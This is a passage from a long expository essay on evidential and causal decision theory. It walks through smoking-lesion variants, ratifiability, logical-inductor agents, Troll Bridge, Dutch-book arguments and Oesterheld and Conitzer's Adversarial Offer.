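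A commenter under the post worked out the general case. If the share n of robots that are smoke-lovers is below 0.9, then k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²), which again gives 1.5 when n is 0.5. Above 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke a fraction 10 − 9/n of the time, or about 53% when n is 0.95. Abstaining is less reassuring there because most abstainers are smoke-lovers too. The commenter confirmed both results with a simulation.

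The hunter destroys the same robots whichever theory the robots follow, so the evidential smoke-lovers give up 10 for nothing. Demski adds that choosing a policy in advance would not help, because the robots would gain nothing from knowing even less than they already do. Demski admits that this is a bad way to design an agent, but does not find it unrealistic as an extrapolation of 2017's AI systems or as a model of how little people know about their own values.

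### Treutlein's reversed case

Johannes Treutlein replied in the comments with a case where the same ignorance hurts causal agents. The hunter behaves as before, but the robots no longer mind being destroyed. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking, then loses 100 to illness unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is therefore worth +10 to a smoke-lover that will be destroyed and −90 to one that won't. The other robots lose 100 by smoking, whether or not the hunter destroys them. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

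A smoke-lover *is* going to be destroyed, so it should smoke. A causal smoke-lover gives this a probability of only 0.5:

U(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

It abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that a robot of the other kind would never choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover:

V(smoke) ≈ 1 × 10 + 0 × (−90) = 10

A self-aware evidential agent smokes, which is the better choice. This depends on other smoke-lovers smoking too. If all the robots smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence, so an evidential smoke-lover would also compute −40, and none of them would start smoking.

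Another commenter defended the causal answer with a story about a magic sword, which helps good people do heroic things but makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. Someone who does not know whether they are good, and lives among mostly evil people, seems wise to leave the sword alone. A good person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and conclude that they are good, but the robots are supposed to lack that extra information.

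Treutlein's diagnosis is that the robots' calculation combines two inconsistent states of knowledge. The probabilities come from a module that doesn't know whether the robot is a smoke-lover, while the utilities come from one that does. A smoke-lover even considers the possibility that it is the other kind of robot, and then values that possibility as a smoke-lover would. If the robot is really unsure what it wants, it should use each kind's own utilities:

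V(a) = P(lover | a) × V(a for a lover) + P(other | a) × V(a for the other kind)

In Demski's original case, robots of both kinds then make the same calculation. If their acts are no evidence of their kind, smoking scores 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining scores −50. Both kinds therefore smoke, so smoking is no evidence of kind, as assumed, and the conflict with CDT disappears. The robots that dislike smoking lose 1 each, which is reasonable given that they don't know what they like.

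If Treutlein is right, the repaired case shows what goes wrong when an agent's beliefs and utilities draw on different information, and it has little bearing on EDT in particular. The robots' ignorance still matters for engineering because a designer could accidentally build a system with this split.

Another comment under the post reflects a common misreading of EDT. The commenter described an agent considering a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, with even odds. At a loss of 10, the agent can first run a computation that moves the probability of success to either 1% or 99%. Running it and going ahead only if the answer is 99% is the sensible plan, worth 34.5 on average. The commenter thought that an evidential agent might skip the computation and go ahead, because agents that go ahead have usually seen a favourable answer. Demski replied that an evidential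 agent conditions on everything it knows, including the fact that it has not run the computation, and given that fact, going ahead is worth −450.

### Using the evidence without claiming the influence

Treutlein's case nearly persuaded Demski to give up on CDT. In a follow-up, Demski offered a more natural example of the same kind. A football fan who keeps forgetting which team is their favourite is looking at mugs for several teams. They would love a mug with their own team's badge and hate any other. They know that when they buy team merchandise on impulse, they almost always pick the right team.

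Suppose there are four teams, the right mug is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, and the fan's purchases are right 90% of the time. For an evidential fan, buying a mug is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A causal fan treats the favourite team as something the choice cannot affect, gives each mug a 25% chance of being right, and values it at −5. So the causal fan goes home without a mug. (To keep this case from being ill-posed as well, Demski supposes that the fan's brain adds a tiny bonus to the favourite team's mug, which is enough to break a tie.)

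Demski concluded that EDT goes wrong by confusing evidence with influence, while CDT goes wrong by throwing out the evidence along with the influence. The robots should not act as if smoking could get them destroyed, but the fan should make use of what the choice reveals. To get both right, Demski proposed a hybrid rule. An agent may choose an act a* only if, for every available act a:

E(U | a*, do(a*)) ≥ E(U | a*, do(a))

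The agent first treats its choice of a* as evidence and updates its beliefs. Then, holding those beliefs fixed, it compares the causal effects of all the acts. It may choose a* only if a* still comes out best.

In the original robot case, smoke-lovers smoke, because smoking adds 10 utility regardless of what they have learned about which kind of robot they are. The fan may buy any of the mugs, since picking one is evidence that it is the favourite team's, or may buy nothing, since that choice gives no evidence about which team is the favourite. Treutlein's smoke-lovers also have two permissible choices. A smoke-lover that smokes learns that it will be destroyed and is glad to be smoking, while one that abstains remains unsure, so smoking looks too risky to it.

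The rule therefore permits the right act in each case without always selecting it. Demski found that trying to fix this by choosing the permissible act with the highest expected utility can bring back the evidential mistake. Suppose Treutlein's smoke-lovers also hate being smoke-lovers, and value it at −1,000. One that smokes is sure it is a smoke-lover and expects a utility of −990. One that abstains thinks the chance is only 0.5 and expects −500. A smoke-lover would therefore abstain to stay uncertain, although abstaining does not change whether it is one.

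Demski soon recognised the hybrid rule as the requirement of ratifiability, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had introduced to bring EDT's verdicts closer to those of causal decision theory. Sometimes no act meets this requirement. Suppose an agent picks heads or tails and wins a prize if an opponent, who is good at predicting the agent, guesses its choice wrong. Whichever side the agent settles on, it then wants to switch. Game theorists deal with this by allowing *mixed strategies*, which give each act a probability, and here the agent can settle on tossing a fair coin.

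### When the two theories permit the same choices

Once agents choose mixed strategies and know which one they have chosen, Demski could prove that EDT and CDT agree. Call the agent's strategy d. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The strategy gives every act a probability of at least ε, where ε is small but above zero.
- It gives an act more than ε only if no other act has a higher expected utility, by the evidential formula for an evidential agent and the causal formula for a causal agent.
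- The agent knows d when it calculates these expected utilities.
- Only d and an independent random draw determine the act.

Under these assumptions, exactly the same strategies are open to an evidential agent and a causal one.

To prove it, let x describe everything that the act does not affect, such as a lesion or the contents of a box. Once d is fixed, the random draw alone decides which act the agent performs, and the draw is independent of x. So the act carries no further information about x:

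P(x | a, d) = P(x | d)

An intervention on the act leaves everything that is not downstream of it as it was:

P(x | do(a), d) = P(x | d)

The two theories therefore give x the same probability. Given x and the act, the later consequences are also equally likely under both theories, because the same causal processes produce them. Summing over all the possible x gives, for every outcome o:

P(o | a, d) = P(o | do(a), d)

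Each act then has the same expected utility under both theories, so the same acts are best. The second assumption therefore permits the same strategies under both. The first assumption ensures that the agent never conditions on an act with probability zero.

This is a strong form of the tickle defence. The agent's knowledge of its own strategy screens off its act from the lesion, so an evidential agent smokes. But the same proof covers Newcomb's problem if the predictor can work out the agent's strategy but cannot foresee the random draw. If the agent's strategy is to take one box almost every time, the agent knows this and is already confident that the million is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes on this occasion would be no evidence against the million and would bring another $1,000, so the strategy violates the second assumption. The only permissible strategy is to take both boxes except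 when exploring. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty.

The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma against a copy if the copy makes its own random draws. Each agent already knows how likely the other is to cooperate, so its own choice gives it no further evidence about the other's, and it defects as a causal agent would.

This is a serious drawback for anyone who liked EDT because it one-boxes and cooperates with copies. Demski accepted the drawback and concluded that neither theory's way of comparing single acts is suited to these problems. Agents would have to do better by other means, such as bargaining or choosing a policy before they observe anything.

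One might object that an evidential agent should judge whole mixed strategies by what choosing them would indicate. Choosing the strategy "almost always take one box" would be strong evidence that the opaque box contains the money. Demski agrees that the proof fails if agents choose strategies in this way. But an agent that already knows its strategy gives every other strategy probability zero, so it cannot condition on choosing one of them. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will decide can still treat one-boxing as good news, so the disagreement is about whether an agent should know its decision while it is still deciding.

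Exact self-knowledge isn't essential. Demski also considered agents that know their strategy to within a small error and whose choice probabilities change smoothly with their beliefs. For these agents, the evidential and causal scores of each act differ only slightly, and the difference shrinks with the error. An agent might gain such knowledge by reading its own source code or through long experience. Demski found a similar convergence in agents that use logical inductors, algorithms that learn to assign probabilities to logical statements, including statements about themselves. Demski doubted that advanced AI systems would face any fundamental barrier to introspection.

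Philosophers who model deliberation as a gradual process find that EDT and CDT agree less completely. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, finds that deliberation can bring EDT into line with CDT except where agents expect not to be fully effective. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, shows that the approach can fail to give a firm answer when each choice makes the other look better.

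The LessWrong post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* argues that abstaining from smoking because one can't stand tobacco is good news, but abstaining to avoid cancer is neutral news, since people who enjoy smoking and give it up get cancer as often as those who carry on. An evidential agent should therefore ignore cancer when it decides. According to the post, this reasoning cannot justify two-boxing or defecting. The cases do seem to differ, because people who abstain for their health don't avoid the lesion, whereas people who take one box to get the million usually get it. This reading might therefore allow an agent that knows its desires and reasons, but not yet its decision, to smoke and still take one box. Whether such an agent is possible depends on how far its desires and reasons already determine its decision.

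### A predictor who foresees the random draw

The fourth assumption rules out predictors who can foresee the random draw itself. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem can do this, an evidential agent that knows its own strategy still takes one box, because the draw is evidence about the prediction. A causal agent still takes both boxes.

This exception did not trouble Demski at first. An agent normally learns what causes what by varying its acts at random and seeing what changes. If something always matches the agent's random draws, the agent cannot find out by experiment that its acts don't cause it. Demski suggested that the agent should then treat it as an effect of its act, in which case a causal agent facing a perfect predictor would take one box too.

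XOR blackmail changed Demski's mind. If the blackmailer can foresee each random draw, refusing remains correlated with disaster even when the agent knows its own strategy, so an evidential agent that receives the letter still pays.

Demski's suggestion would require a causal agent to treat the disaster as an effect of refusing. This is much harder to accept than treating a prediction as an effect of the act it predicts, because the termites or the scandal would have been there without any predictor. People seem to have a clear idea of what causes what here, and the agent could not have learned it by experimenting after letters arrive. Demski was unsure where that idea comes from and whether to trust it, and became much less optimistic about explaining away the difference between the theories.

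### A lesion that changes how people decide

The statistician Radford Neal raises a different objection to the tickle defence in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). In his example, everyone wants to smoke and knows the statistics, but the lesion affects which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to follow a rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT, and people without it tend to follow one that recommends abstaining. Nobody feels a telltale desire before deciding, so smoking is real evidence of the lesion, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

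Neal considers two objections to this case. Arif Ahmed thinks it is absurd, because a lesion that causes smoking should also cause it in people who have never heard of the correlation, and their decision rule would not affect whether they smoke. Neal answers by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation. Ellery Eells assumed that all rational people use the same decision rule, so a lesion could affect their acts only through their beliefs and desires. Neal replies that thoughtful people have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades and still disagree about the right rule, so at least some of them are mistaken.

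Demski's complaint does not apply to this case because the population follows a mixture of theories. But the case works only if the agent cannot tell which rule it follows, and a program that can read its own code usually could. An agent that knows it follows EDT can infer that it probably lacks the lesion. Choosing to smoke after an evidential calculation would then be little further evidence that it has the lesion, unless the lesion can also corrupt the calculation.

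Neal also argues that an evidential agent would pay for a test to find out whether it has the lesion, and would then smoke whatever the result, which seems irrational. With Schwarz's figures, the agent would do this only if paying for the test is itself good news. If people who pay have the ordinary 0.5 risk of cancer, testing and then smoking is worth −4, while abstaining without a test is worth −2, so the agent would refuse even a free test. If paying is a sign of following EDT, and so of having only a 0.2 risk, testing and then smoking is worth −1, and the agent would pay up to 1. Either way, the agent would base its decision about the test on what that decision indicates, even though the result would not change what it does next.

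### Predictors without special powers

Neal mainly aims to describe a version of Newcomb's problem that someone could actually set up. The predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as their education or brain volume, and already knows how often people in each category take one box. In one example, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor fills the box for a random 13.9% of the larger category and for everyone in the smaller one. The predictor is then right about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

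An evidential agent that doesn't know its category expects about $770,000 from one box and $231,000 from both, so it takes one. If it learns it is in the larger category, its chance of finding the million is 13.9% whatever it does. It then expects $139,000 from one box and $140,000 from both, so it takes both. In the smaller category it is certain of the million and again takes both. To reach the causal answer here, the agent only has to know what the predictor knows, and it needs no insight into its own reasoning.

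Neal argues that taking both boxes is right even for someone who doesn't know their category, using an "impersonal" version of the problem. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and consider these equally likely. A typical participant who takes one box should be 80% confident that most others do too, and so expects $800,000, compared with $201,000 for taking both. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. Yet either everyone gets the million or nobody does, and in both cases the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

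This is a good reply to the argument that one-boxers end up richer, but an evidentialist can widen the comparison to many towns. If the towns are of equal size, and half have 80% one-boxers and half have 20%, one-boxers average $800,000 across all the towns and two-boxers average $201,000, because most one-boxers live in towns where the boxes are full.

Neal thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts. If the simulation would be conscious, a participant cannot tell whether they are the person or the simulation. A simulated participant's choice causes the box to be full or empty, so Neal holds that CDT recommends taking only one box. He thus defends CDT in both versions, arguing that the right answer depends on what causes the box's contents.

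### Judging a theory by imposing it on everyone

Sjölander complains that writers on Newcomb's problem often declare one theory better without saying how they measure performance. The paper proposes judging theories from the position of a policy-maker who could impose one decision theory on a whole population and wants the highest average utility. By this measure, CDT does at least as well as EDT if the agents have correct beliefs and their theory affects their utility only through their acts. Agents who share the same correct beliefs about the population and follow the same theory all perform the same act, and CDT picks the act that is best when everyone performs it.

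For the smoking lesion, this result depends on the proof's assumption that evidential agents use the correlations that hold in the existing population. If the policy-maker made everyone follow EDT, the correlation between smoking and the lesion would vanish, as in Demski's complaint, and agents who noticed this would smoke. EDT therefore does worse only while its followers rely on statistics from before they adopted it.

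Sjölander also defines a "personal" decision theory, which tells agents to maximise their own utility instead of the population's average. Suppose 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% would be better off abstaining. Under Sjölander's version of CDT, everyone smokes and 70% do well. Under personal decision theory, everyone does well if they all know exactly how each act would turn out for them. Much of the theory's advantage therefore comes from assuming that its followers know more. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understood CDT in this personal way.

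In Newcomb's problem, a person's decision theory can affect their utility in another way, because the predictor may detect it. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. If evidential agents take one box and causal agents take both, CDT gains x from the transparent box and loses zΔ from the opaque one. So CDT does better only if:

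Δ < x / z

With the usual sums, x / z is 0.001, so EDT does better if the choice of theory shifts the prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor goes only by age and education, the choice would not affect the prediction, and CDT would earn $1,000 more. But a predictor who reads a program's source code would almost certainly notice the change, so the program's developer would do better to give it EDT. That advantage depends on the program taking one box, which it would not do if it satisfied the four assumptions of Demski's proof.

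## Agents that are uncertain about their own computations

Demski's proof covers agents that know their own strategy. A program can have its complete source code and still not know its strategy. If it ran the code on its present decision to find out what it will do, that run would include the same attempt, and so on without end. It has to estimate its own choice, much as a mathematician estimates whether an unproved conjecture is true. Demski examined whether evidential and causal agents still agree when they are uncertain about their own choices, using agents that learn about their own reasoning from a logical inductor. The evidential agent takes both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem, and the causal agent pays in XOR blackmail, which reverses the textbook verdicts.

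### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory requires a coherent reasoner to be certain of the result of every calculation. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that can be uncertain about such facts and still be hard to exploit.

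"Logical Induction" models a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day. A slow process of deduction publishes proved statements one after another. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares, and a series of prices is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

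In a logical inductor, the price of a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7 must settle near 10 cents as n grows, long before anyone has computed the digits (assuming there is no quick way to predict them). If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell every such share, pay out on about one in ten, and make an average of 20 cents per share forever.

Traders can also trade shares in statements about the market's own prices, so a logical inductor learns what its own probabilities are. It can handle self-referential statements, such as "the price of this share on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the statement would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly above, the statement would be false and they would sell. The price therefore ends up so close to 80 cents that traders cannot tell which side it is on.

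Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes such prices, but it is far too slow to use, and its guarantees are about the long run. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, so an agent needs another rule for choosing acts.

### Two agents and two theorems

Researchers at MIRI considered two such rules. Both agents face a long series of rounds of the same problem and use day n's prices in round n. LIEDT, the evidential agent, scores an act by the expected utility given that it takes the act. LICDT, the causal agent, scores it by the expected utility given that it takes the act *while exploring*:

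LIEDT: E(U | a)

LICDT: E(U | a, exploring)

The extra condition is meant to serve as an experiment. If an agent takes an act at random, the act should give it no evidence about copies of itself or about predictors who have studied its habits, so whatever follows should be an effect of the act.

Both agents explore whenever the self-referential statement "the price of this share is below ε" is true, where ε is small. This happens in about a fraction ε of the rounds, and the market cannot predict which ones. When an agent explores, it takes the act it considers least likely given that it is exploring. Every act is therefore taken occasionally, and the agent never has to condition on an act with probability zero.

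Demski's version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor who uses the same logical inductor as the agent and so knows exactly as much about the agent as it knows about itself. Let q be the probability that the agent takes one box, according to that inductor. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability q. A full box is worth 10, and taking one box means giving up 1, so the expected payoff is 10q − 1 for one box and 10q for both. The inductor can see its own price q, and over time it learns these two formulas. For LIEDT:

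E(U | one box) = 10q − 1

E(U | both boxes) = 10q

Taking both boxes always looks better by 1, so LIEDT eventually takes both whenever it isn't exploring. If it explores in 2% of rounds and takes one box in half of those, q falls to 0.01 and it earns about 0.1 per round, whereas an agent that nearly always took one box would earn about 9.

In Demski's version of XOR blackmail, the blackmailer's letter is a demand for 1 and the disaster costs 2, as before. The blackmailer foresees every act, including the exploratory ones. LICDT looks at rounds in which it received a letter and explored. In those rounds, it lost 1 when it paid, because there was no disaster, and 2 when it refused, because there was one. It concludes that paying is better and pays in ordinary rounds too.

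Demski thinks that LIEDT and LICDT are faithful versions of EDT and CDT, and that the textbook verdicts depend on an unstated assumption about what an agent knows about its own algorithm.

On this reading, the two agents are more like each other than either is like its textbook description. Both take two boxes and refuse the blackmailer when the predictor knows no more than they do, but take one box and pay the blackmailer when the predictor knows the act itself. Demski did not write out a proof of the whole pattern, but suggested a principle behind it, the *law of logical causality*, under which an agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to that act.

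As in the ratifiability theorem, an agent's self-knowledge screens off its act from anything that is no better informed than the agent. Anything that is better informed and matches even the agent's random acts counts as an effect of those acts. LICDT therefore treats the disaster as an effect of its refusal, so it pays.

### What Demski proved about their agreement

The ratifiability theorem assumes that the agent knows its strategy. With logical inductors, the agent has to learn this, and the results are weaker.

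Demski considers only "fair" problems, which meet two conditions. Agents with the same long-run probability of taking each act must get the same long-run payoffs from each act. An act must also have the same payoff whether the agent chooses it deliberately or takes it while exploring. Without the second condition, an environment could reward one theory and punish the other just by making payoffs depend on why the agent acted.

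Suppose also that the payoffs change smoothly as the agent's probabilities change. Then at least one equilibrium exists, which is a set of probabilities that gives the agent no reason to shift towards any other act. Both agents have the same equilibria, and if either agent's behaviour converges, it converges to one of them. But Demski did not show that their behaviour converges, or that both agents reach the same equilibrium when there are several.

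Demski conjectured that, given a suitable inductor for each, the two agents can reach exactly the same equilibria in a narrower class of problems, where the payoff depends only on the act and the inductor's probabilities for the acts. The only full proof of matching behaviour covers problems where each act has a different fixed payoff. Demski called that theorem "fairly boring", since nobody expected the theories to disagree there.

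### Acts an agent is sure it will not take

All of this relies on exploration, which both agents need because of what researchers call the "five-and-ten" problem. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for proofs of what it will get from each act and follows the first pair of answers it finds. If it finds a proof that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, it takes the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is then true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and, in ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.

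The agent can complete this circular argument without outside help. *Löb's theorem* states that if a logical system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The agent can prove that if the bad statement about the $10 is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove the statement itself, and so it does not take the $10.

The difficulty remains when agents use probabilities. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) describes a version for markets, where bets conditional on an act are void if the agent does not take it. A rich trader can bet heavily that an option would turn out badly, which lowers its conditional value, so the agent avoids it. The trader then gets the money back and can repeat the bet forever, and no one learns what the option was worth.

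Exploration deters such traders, because they lose money whenever the agent tries the option. The chicken rule, under which an agent that finds a proof of what it will do does something else, has the same purpose. In an intermediate version, the agent takes any act to which it assigns a probability below some small ε.

Demski later found that this last rule can lead the agent to refuse the XOR blackmailer, but for the absurd reason that it is too confident it will pay. Suppose the rule doesn't allow the agent to be more than 99% sure of what it will do, and disasters are extremely rare. If the agent paid often, nearly every letter would arrive because it was about to pay. On opening one, it would be more than 99% sure of paying, so the rule would make it refuse. The blackmailer foresees this and seldom writes, so the agent keeps its money. The same rule makes the agent lose the prize in Newcomb's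 problem when the boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only for agents that will leave the small one. After enough full boxes, the agent becomes too sure that it will take only the large box, so the rule makes it take both, and the predictor stops filling the large box.

Forced exploration is also dangerous. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski points out that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world if it had one. Demski prefers agents that experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk, but such agents may never try an act they wrongly believe to be catastrophic.

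### Troll Bridge

Combining logical reasoning with rules like these leads to an even stranger failure. Sam Eisenstat found the argument, which Demski presents as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. If it crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the simplest version, the agent reasons with the standard axioms of arithmetic and takes the act for which it can prove the highest payoff. The "dumb reason" is an inconsistency in those axioms, which would let it prove anything. The agent can go through the following argument:

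1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose I cross all the same.
3. My code would let me cross only if I had also proved a better payoff for crossing. My axioms then give two different payoffs for the same act, so they are inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge if my axioms are inconsistent, so I get −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing really does lead to −10.
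6. By Löb's theorem, I can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10.

The agent can also prove that staying is worth 0, so it stays. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the troll would have done nothing to an agent that crossed because it had proved crossing best.

Staying could be reasonable for this agent, because it acts only on proofs and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. But Demski objects to the agent becoming *certain* that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as if walking across could make arithmetic inconsistent.

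Demski shows that the argument also defeats an evidential agent that weighs probabilities, even though crossing is worthwhile with these payoffs as long as the chance of an explosion is below one half. This agent takes the act with the higher conditional expected utility, except that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if that exception makes the agent cross. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10, only the exception could make it cross, so crossing would lead to −10. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to −10. It gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove, so it values crossing at −10 however unlikely it had thought an explosion was, and it would stay even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

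Experience may not help either. Demski reports that an exploring agent with a logical inductor can cross for a long time, collecting 10 each round, and then stop permanently when it finds the proof. Here the troll punishes exploratory crossings, which violates the second fairness condition.

Demski has called this "the real smoking lesion". The lesion corresponds to an inconsistency in the agent's reasoning, which would cause both the crossing and the explosion. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be evidence of the inconsistency. Demski's complaint that the original problem requires a population of smokers who choose in some other way doesn't apply to this case.

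One reader defended the agent's reasoning on the grounds that, if it could cross only by using a proof that no consistent system can produce, crossing would show that it was inconsistent, so it should stay. Demski replied that a chess player considering a surprising move should work out what would happen on the board. If the player instead assumes that only a lunatic would make the move, and that a lunatic would play badly afterwards, the move looks bad only because the player has already ruled it out.

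Changing the agent's code does not obviously help. Another reader pointed out that the proof depends on what the agent does when no option is clearly best, but Demski replies that the troll's rule can be changed to match. Eisenstat's argument also works against Scott Garrabrant's proposal that B is a genuine consequence of an untaken act if the proof of B from that act is much shorter than the proof of not-B. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier form of the problem, in which an agent gets 5 for staying out, and otherwise gets 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not.

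A simple trial-and-error learner can avoid this problem if the troll punishes only exploration and the learner starts out optimistic about the bridge. It crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. It doesn't look for proofs about itself, so it never finds the one that would stop it from crossing. Demski used the case to test accounts of what would happen if an agent acted differently, and did not expect trolls to be a practical danger.

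### Bets against causal expectations

Troll Bridge suggests that an agent should be able to separate what it thinks an act would cause from what it would infer on learning that it had taken the act. But Demski argued in 2020 that if an agent's causal and conditional expectations differ for any act it might take, a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent can sell it a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss, known as a *Dutch book*.

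In a small Newcomb problem, the transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. A causal agent that is still deciding gives itself a 10% chance of taking one box. By causal reasoning, the opaque box is full with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does, so taking one box has an expected value of $1. Conditional on the agent taking one box, the opaque box is certainly full, so the expected value is $10.

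Before the agent decides, the bookmaker offers it a ticket for $0.40. The ticket pays the contents of the box minus $1 if the agent takes one box, and is void if it takes both. The agent believes that the ticket will pay $9 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. It bets in line with its beliefs, so it values the ticket at $0.90 and buys it.

As the agent makes its choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $0.20. The agent now reasons causally. If it takes one box, the box is full with probability 0.1, so the ticket's expected value is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If it takes both boxes, the ticket is void. Either way, the agent prefers the $0.20, so it sells the ticket and has lost $0.20 for certain.

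The same scheme works for any act a with a positive probability. The bookmaker can charge up to P(a) times the gap between the two expectations. If the agent is certain it will take both boxes, the ticket is worthless from the start and there is no Dutch book. Demski accepts this limit but thinks realistic agents are rarely certain of their acts. The money at stake also shrinks with the probability of the act, so an agent with limited computing power might reasonably tolerate large gaps for acts it will almost never take.

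A causal theorist might say that, between the two offers, the agent learns what it is about to do. Demski replies that the agent makes no new observation, and that even if it did, nobody should buy a ticket that they will want to sell at a loss no matter what they learn.

A commenter made a stronger objection. Suppose the agent will take one box only if exploration forces it to. An agent that intends to take both boxes buys the ticket in case exploration makes it take one. It sells the ticket back as part of taking both boxes, when the ticket is void anyway. If exploration does make it take one box, it still has the ticket, which pays, so the agent has no guaranteed loss. Demski replies that CDT is meant to advise every agent, including one that might take one box for other reasons, and that it would advise that agent to sell the ticket in every case. This reply is less convincing to someone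 who thinks of CDT as a program rather than a source of advice.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) uses a puzzle about an agent that loses its memory to reach a similar verdict on CDT. It argues that CDT goes wrong by letting an agent's choice depend on the values of outcomes the agent knows are impossible. For example, in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a causal agent takes both boxes partly because of the payoff for taking both when both contain money, which it knows nobody will receive.

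An evidential agent fails at Troll Bridge, so Demski did not conclude that agents should just follow EDT. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes that causal expectations should equal conditional ones in real situations, but that the agent should not *compute* them from the conditional ones. Suppose an agent keeps a separate causal expectation of 10 for crossing. In step 1 of the troll argument, it imagines having proved that crossing leads to −10. This lowers the conditional expectation, but the causal one can stay at 10. Within the hypothesis, the agent may then cross because crossing looks good, so the troll has no reason to blow up the bridge. Step 3 therefore fails, and the agent never finds the proof. Both expectations remain at 10, so a bookmaker has no difference between them to exploit.

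It is unclear what would make the two expectations agree in the first place. Demski considers an agent that faces the $1 and $10 problem repeatedly. Under one hypothesis, taking both boxes always yields $1 more than taking one. Under the other, taking one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1. An agent that favours the first hypothesis, takes one box and finds $10 will conclude that taking both would have yielded $11. It cannot go back and check, so the mistaken belief can persist indefinitely. Bets that are cancelled when the agent does something else would favour the second hypothesis, but Demski had not found a way to build them that is also safe from the troll.

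The argument also counts against theories that recommend one-boxing for reasons other than evidence. When the predictor knows no more than the agent, even conditional expectations favour taking both boxes. If a theory values one-boxing above its conditional expectation, on the grounds that the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm, its followers can be exploited with the same tickets.

### Buying a box that is probably empty

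Oesterheld and Conitzer found cases in which a causal agent loses money without side bets. In their "Adversarial Offer", a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

If he buys a box, it contains the $3 with probability 0.25. On average, the box is therefore worth $0.75 and he loses $0.25, so an evidential agent would not buy one.

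A causal buyer treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with probability 1/2 or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it, expecting to gain at least $0.50.

In a two-day version, the loss is certain rather than expected. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. He treats his Tuesday choice as an event to predict, like any other. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

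Some causal theorists doubt that anyone could predict them so well, but the seller only needs to do better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box she fills. A causal buyer then values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth less than $0.95 on average. Most people are that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that had won 61% more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against human players. If the buyer were a deterministic program, a seller with its source code could predict its choice perfectly.

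Tossing a coin between the boxes would protect the buyer if the seller could not foresee the result. He would then find $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. But standard CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the better box, and the seller can leave both boxes empty if she predicts a toss. In that case every option, including the toss, looks wrong to the buyer once he knows he will choose it, so requiring his choice to be ratifiable doesn't help him either.

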